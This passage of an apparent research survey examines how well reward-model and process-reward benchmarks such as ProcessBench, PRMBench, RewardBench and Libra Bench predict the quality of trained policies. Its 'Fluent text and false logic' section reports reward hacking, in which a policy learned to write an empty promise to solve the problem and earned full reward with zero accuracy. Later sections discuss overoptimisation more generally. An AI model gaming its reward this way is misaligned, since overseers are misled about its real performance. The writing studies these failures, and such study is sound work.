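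Oddly, models from 2026 score below o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. The prompts and settings may differ, so the comparison is rough. The newer models may also flag more steps as wrong. On the science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*, GPT-5.5 with thinking off picked a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of flawed solutions and missed the error in 18.1%. The four best process reward models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 22.7% and 52.7%. Some of the steps GPT-5.5 flagged early may contain real flaws that the annotators overlooked, since Zheng and colleagues warn that even ProcessBench's labels may be inaccurate on the hardest problems. If so, labelling errors account for part of the gap.

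Skill at checking mathematical steps doesn't carry over well to other subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's average score fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.4 on LSR-Ben, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 84.4 to 64.4.

On harder mathematics, models also judge steps more accurately than they locate errors. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists results on Hard2Verify, a step-checking benchmark. GPT-5 judged 86.5% of steps correctly but scored 70.6% on identifying the error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83.4% and 52.5%. Most steps in a solution are easy to judge, so a model can judge a high share of them correctly and still miss many errors.

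Reasoning models often abandon a failed approach and try another, so a grader that reads only the earlier steps may mark the abandoned attempt as the first error. Zhang and colleagues built GPRM to read the later steps too, along with its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, showing a grader the later steps cut the share of cases in which it identified the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Seeing later steps presumably matters little for short textbook solutions, but it could matter a great deal for the long working-out that Libra Bench removes.

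### Different kinds of error

ProcessBench doesn't record what kind of mistake a step contains. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, started from correct solutions and had GPT-4o plant errors of chosen kinds. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps, in nine categories:

| Group | What the grader has to handle |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Unnecessary steps; circular reasoning |
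| Soundness | False statements; contradictions between steps; rules from the wrong domain; confident errors |
| Sensitivity | Missing conditions; subtly altered statements; several correct solutions to one problem |

Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. The planted errors let researchers see what a grader misses, but they may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes when solving the problem.

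PRMBench tests graders on every step and uses the standard F1 for wrong steps, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that are flagged). The overall PRMScore combines this with the equivalent F1 for correct steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical counterpart, gives the formula as an equal-weight average of the two. By that formula, a grader that marked every step as correct would still score about 46, because only 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in an average solution are wrong.

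People scored 83.8 on PRMBench. The best models in the original study, o1-mini and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8 (o1-mini on a sample of 394 cases), and GPRM-14B reached 74.6 in 2026. Many process reward models did poorly because they accepted nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones.

PRMBench counts unnecessary steps against a solution even though they don't make it wrong, so a low PRMScore doesn't always mean that a grader misses mathematical errors. Process reward models averaged 51.7 on simplicity and 60.0 on soundness. The soundness score is the better measure of whether a grader can detect false steps.

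Song and colleagues also had seven process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. The models' choices were right 72.7% to 75.1% of the time, and these results had a rank correlation of only −0.05 with their PRMScores. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but the second-best selection result. The selection results are too close together for the correlation to be very informative, but they do show that graders with very different PRMScores can perform almost the same when they are tested only on whether they picked a right final answer.

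### Fluent text and false logic

A good score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee that a process reward model is safe to train on. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed ProcessBench solutions in two ways. Some changes kept the meaning, such as rephrasing a step or making it wordier, and shouldn't affect a good grader's scores. Others broke the logic, such as adding a false assumption or pairing the solution with a different question, and should lower its scores sharply.

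The test covered two process reward models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Rewording rarely changed their scores by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they seem largely free of the preference for length and style that *RM-Bench* found in scalar reward models. But they often missed corrupted logic, and each detected some kinds of corruption better than others.

Tiwari and colleagues then used the scores as the only reward in GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but no more than about 4% of the answers were correct. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no wrong step,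 so a reward model trained to find wrong steps does not penalize it.

To see what the policy had learned from the Skywork model, the researchers reworded the policy's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for answers by the untrained policy. The rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain from training, which they attribute to style. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that rewording hardly matters. The likely explanation is that training pushed the policy towards phrasings that the reward model happens to score highly and that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

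The experiment was harsh. AIME problems are far too hard for such a small policy, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and no other reward constrained it. A stronger policy on easier problems might have done better. Still, *LSR-Ben* reports that the Qwen reward model scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above GPT-4o's 61.9. Finding the first error in a real attempt is evidently a different skill from distinguishing an attempt from an empty promise, and ProcessBench tests only error-finding.

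### Grading proofs

VerifyBench leaves out proofs, which have no final answer to match. Researchers have built proof-grading benchmarks from human grades, usually on the 0-to-7 scale used in mathematical olympiads.

The largest part of this work uses olympiad problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* includes 1,000 graded proofs, with roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect ones. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also uses 1,000 graded proofs, but mainly measures whether a judge and a human agree on which proofs pass, meaning they score at least 6 out of 7. This is close to what a developer needs for training or selection, where a proof that scores 1 is little more useful than one that scores 0. The judges in that study also read a correct solution, which many research problems don't have.

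Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error matched a deduction in the marking scheme, so the researchers knew what a grader should find. Two human experts and 20 language models graded the resulting 48 solutions. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 out of 1, higher than any model's, on a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more heavily. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little, but the result fits the over-generous grades that MathArena found in two of its three judges.

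Automatic grades can still be good enough to compare systems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a method for solving olympiad problems. Human experts graded one full run with each of two Gemini models without seeing the automatic grades, and the two sets of grades were highly consistent. The paper suggests treating any divergence between them as a possible sign that the solver has started to exploit the grader. This check seems sensible, though experts would have to keep grading at least a sample.

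### When final-answer labels are enough

One argument for final-answer labels is that all these alternatives take more work and are open to dispute. A program or a small language model can compare two final answers in moments, while ProcessBench needed at least three experts per solution and still lost almost a third of its cases. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, pairs of human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. A final-answer check is also harder to exploit, and would have given no reward to the policy that promised to solve the problem and stopped.

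This is a good defence where a right answer is strong evidence of right reasoning, or where the user only needs the answer. ProcessBench's counts show roughly where that evidence weakens. A grader that found every faulty step and accepted only solutions without one would agree with 98.3% of the final-answer labels on ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, so those labels serve almost as well as expert ones. It would agree with 90.6% of the labels on MATH but only 74.1% on Omni-MATH, because it would reject 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers.

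The labels are also weaker when an answer is easy to guess, as in multiple-choice questions, and they don't exist for most proofs. On problems as hard as Omni-MATH's, they can reward a judge for the wrong behaviour, because it would have to accept solutions with faulty steps to score above 74.1%.

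## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

A benchmark with flawed labels can still be useful if the reward models that score higher on it also produce better policies. Several teams have tested this by training policies with different reward models, or using the reward models for best-of-N sampling, and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. Most were testing their own benchmark, but Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested RewardBench in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and had no rival benchmark to promote.

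In the table, a correlation of 1 means that results rise exactly in line with benchmark scores, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Use | Outcome measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Mathematics, code and safety tests | 0.55 |
| RewardMATH (2025 version) | 14 | Best-of-N | Overoptimisation in mathematics | 0.97 in size |
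| Libra Bench | 7 | DPO | AIME scores | Positive, shown as a graph |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-N | Seven general tests | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine general tests | 0.72 |
| RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Another reward model's scores | 0.75 |
| RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model's scores | 0.64 |

All the correlations are positive, but several depend on a handful of reward models, and few of the experiments measure mathematics on its own.

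### Human votes after DPO

Frick and colleagues picked nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each DPO pair used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer from a random place in the ranking as the rejected one. After training, the nine new policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model wrote which answer.

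The nine trained policies had similar Arena scores, from 1,172 to 1,216. On the Arena's usual scale, a 44-point gap means users prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. The original policy scored 1,178. Training with four of the nine reward models lowered that score slightly, though by less than the margin of error.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results, so they would not have helped a developer choose among the nine reward models. The experiment included only models from near the top of RewardBench's ranking, so it doesn't show that the benchmark is misleading in general.

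Of PPE's five correctness domains, mathematics predicted the votes best. The published scores give a correlation of 0.75 between pairwise accuracy on MATH and the Arena score. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.94. Leaving out the top model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to 0.61. Four of PPE's authors also helped develop the Athene models, which came first and second in the votes.

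The votes also measured general chat, and only 500 of the 8,000 training prompts came from MATH. So the result shows that reward models that rank MATH answers well tend to produce policies that people like, but not whether those policies became better at mathematics.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites this as a reason to design leaderboards to find shortcomings. This is sensible because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But the study had only nine reward models and many ways to combine the scores, so some of the improvement could be luck.

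### Tests of mathematics

*RM-Bench* compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained on them using PPO. The reward models came from one series and were those trained on Chatbot Arena, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar data. Policy performance was measured on a combination of mathematics, code and safety tests. It had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 (p = 0.51) with RewardBench scores. These p-values fit a sample of 12, presumably the four reward models counted once in each domain. The 12 points are not independent because they come from only four reward models, and even if they were, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

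For mathematics, the comparison also relied on a doubtful score, Hard accuracy. A reward model can score well on it simply by preferring plainer answers, as the Nectar model did. Even if the policy trained with the Nectar model did well at mathematics, as its Hard accuracy would predict, that score reflected a preference for plainer answers rather than an ability to judge mathematics.

The Libra Bench experiment is closer to the problem that concerns developers of reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues at Meituan started with two policies, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Each policy wrote four answers to every training problem. Seven reward models then labelled the answers right or wrong without seeing the reference answer. The researchers used DPO to train the policies on pairs of answers, one labelled right and the other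 labelled wrong.

Reward models with higher accuracy on Libra Bench generally produced policies with higher AIME scores. The best, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, raised the 7-billion-parameter policy from 55.5% to 57.7% on AIME 2024 and from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. The other policy rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2025. RewardBench scores would have predicted the wrong order here, since Libra-RM-32B-MATH scores 89.1% on that benchmark and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another of the seven reward models, scores 94.3%.

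Each AIME score averages 32 attempts at 30 problems, which leaves a standard error of up to 1.6 points from sampling alone. The gain of 2.2 points on AIME 2024 could be noise, but the gains of 4.1 and 4.7 points are less likely to be. The seven reward models also mix thinking judges with much weaker non-thinking models, so a benchmark that only separated those two groups would show a fairly strong correlation.

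Libra Bench also overlaps with the test whose scores it predicts. It contains answers to the same AIME problems that Zhou and colleagues used to test the policies, and the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote a fifth of those answers. The overlap helps a developer who wants to predict exactly these scores, but it makes the result weaker evidence about other subjects and other policies.

RewardMATH has the strongest figures for mathematics. The r² values that Kim and colleagues found for overoptimisation correspond to correlations with absolute values of 0.97 for RewardMATH's design and 0.17 for RewardBench's. But these results come from best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, and success in best-of-N is a poor predictor of success in training.

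### Best-of-N and PPO disagree

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both uses. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on seven tests, and scores on the mathematics section predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well. These 113 reward models are the largest sample in any of these experiments.

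The choice of policy, however, contributed to the correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies but set them aside, because so many of the 16 answers were right that the selected answers showed little about the reward model. The correlation therefore applies to a fairly weak policy on tests that it often fails.

For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and averaged the results on nine tests. They also published the 17 models' scores on older benchmarks, which makes this the nearest thing here to an outside check on PPE and RM-Bench. Three of the 17 had learned from data with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the PPO results, with and without those three:

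| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three bad models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |

Every benchmark can detect a reward model that has learned its preferences backwards. Among the other 14 reward models, which a developer might consider using, higher scores were associated with worse policies. RewardBench 2 scores still predicted best-of-N results fairly well for these 14, with a correlation of 0.65.

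The reversal comes from five reward models that did not match the policy's training:

| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu base, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench 2 raised this by only 0.4 points, while training with one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it by 6.1. Within the matched group, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy's score, which Malik and colleagues say agrees with earlier work on PPO.

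The Tulu and Llama models in this table both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Six of the reward models built on Tulu learned from the same preference data as one built on Llama. Training with those six led to results between 59.5 and 60.7, compared with 56.4 for the one built on Llama. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap.

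Malik and colleagues do not establish why the mismatch matters so much. The problem seems to arise during training, when the policy starts to write answers that differ from its original ones, or when it learns too slowly from the scores it gets. It can't simply be that the Llama-based reward models misjudge Tulu's answers, because those reward models did best in the best-of-N experiment, which used answers from the same Tulu model.

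They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model rather than downloading the finished reward model. For best-of-N, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing a finished model. They reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which was fair to every reward model but would hide any decline later in the run.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

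Such declines are the usual sign of overoptimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how to measure it with two reward models. One guides the training, and the other, which is not used in training, scores the same policy. The gap between their scores shows how far the policy is exploiting the first model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits the underlying method to Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the data for smaller reward models and can then score the policy at any point, which would be too expensive with human judges. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation persisted, although larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

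Wen and colleagues used this method to test accuracy itself. They trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the outcome was the gain in gold score from optimising for the non-gold model, divided by the gain from optimising for the gold model directly. Gains of 1.5 and 2.0, for example, would give a ratio of 0.75.

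Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The results by subject, given as rank correlations, bear most directly on mathematics:

| Accuracy measured on | Outcome measured on | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | Code | 0.46 | 0.37 |
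| Code | Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |

For PPO, accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs barely predicted the mathematics results, and predicted the code results somewhat better. The weak prediction for mathematics may be partly due to how the results were scored. The gold model is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which could easily misjudge the mathematics, rather than a check of the final answer.

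Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should imply in the simplest case, where a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. A share *d* of any advantage in score is then real, where

d = (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

They calculated the link with accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

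pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of an answer's advantage in score reflects higher true quality. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. In this case, selecting higher-scoring answers always improves true quality on average, but more slowly than the scores suggest.

The experiments did not always follow this pattern. With one reward model as the gold standard, stronger best-of-N selection hardly reduced true quality. With a different gold standard, it reduced quality noticeably for nearly every reward model, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Some of the errors must therefore be more than random noise.

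A small example shows why accuracy can miss them. Suppose a policy writes 50 right and 50 wrong answers to a problem, which makes 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. One reward model puts a single wrong answer at the very top and otherwise ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Another makes its only mistake at the bottom, where it puts one right answer below all the wrong ones. Each loses 50 pairs, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 98%:

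| | Overrates one wrong answer | Underrates one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Best of 2 is right | 74% | 74% |
| Best of all 100 is right | Never | Always |

Reward-model errors can do even more harm in PPO than in best-of-N, because PPO can train the policy to produce more of the kind of answer the reward model overrates. In an extreme case, from the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the policy learned to write that it would solve the problem and then end its response without a solution.

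In Wen and colleagues' experiments, testing with five answers to each prompt instead of two only slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best choice of test answers also depended on the method. For PPO, accuracy predicted results better when the chosen answers came from near the top of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-N, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

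*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* suggests that poor calibration may also make benchmark scores less predictive of policy performance, since benchmarks that test only how responses are ranked don't measure calibration. The prompt offset makes this plausible, but the one calibration measure that Wen and colleagues tried, expected calibration error, had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06 with their outcomes.

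### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Apart from overoptimisation, where a policy learns too well from a flawed score, a policy can also learn too little from an accurate score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

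Suppose the policy writes each of the four answers to the primes problem a quarter of the time. The first reward model below gives the invented scores from earlier and misranks one of the four pairs. The second ranks every pair correctly but gives the answers nearly equal scores.

| Answer | First model's score | Difference from mean | Second model's score | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
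| Full solution, 77 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| Bare 77 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| Neat but wrong 78 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 58 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Variance | 0.875 | | 0.00025 | |

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards an answer is proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The first reward model therefore pushes the policy towards the full solution 50 times as hard as the second. It also pushes towards the wrong 78, but the policy will probably still improve faster with it early in training.

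Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

(average variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises this minimum tenfold. The limit holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. They also prove that, for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model can succeed by scoring one excellent answer far above the rest, even if it ranks all the others in the wrong order.

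Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that penalises counting 1 as a prime and ignores everything else would give a strong signal to a policy that often makes that mistake, and none to one that never does. For the same reason, developers who use verifiable rewards prefer problems that the policy solves some of the time. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers, so it peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0.0475 when p is 5%.

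To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate it, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all six on a common scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units, then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on general prompts.

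| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate but compressed reward than with the less accurate reward models.

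The negative correlations depend on the sixth, artificial reward model, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. The last column is more worrying for benchmarks. Like a benchmark, it is based on answers from other models, and a developer who relied on it would choose the reward model that was worst at judging this policy's answers.

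Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own answers than Razin and colleagues did. It lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on why the reward models make errors. Wen and colleagues' models differed in how many wrong labels they had learned from, which probably harms judgement of all answers alike, whereas Razin and colleagues' models differed in which answers they had learned from.

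It is less clear how much the variance problem affects GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would turn the second reward model's tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and that model would train the policy better than the first. Razin and colleagues ran some of their experiments with GRPO and argue that the theory's implications also apply to it, but the division should at least weaken the effect.

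Low reward variance does not hurt best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In training, low variance matters less as training continues. Reward models with high variance but lower accuracy led to faster gains at first, but the gains levelled off sooner and could turn into losses through overoptimisation.

Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, on several starting policies. The best reward model differed between policies and was not always the most accurate one. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them.

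These results make it hard to defend a single ranking of reward models for training, but a trained policy is also an imperfect measure of a reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that judging a reward model by the policy it trains also tests the training algorithm, the amount of computation and many other settings. Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models using DPO and only one starting policy, and the models might well rank differently with PPO.
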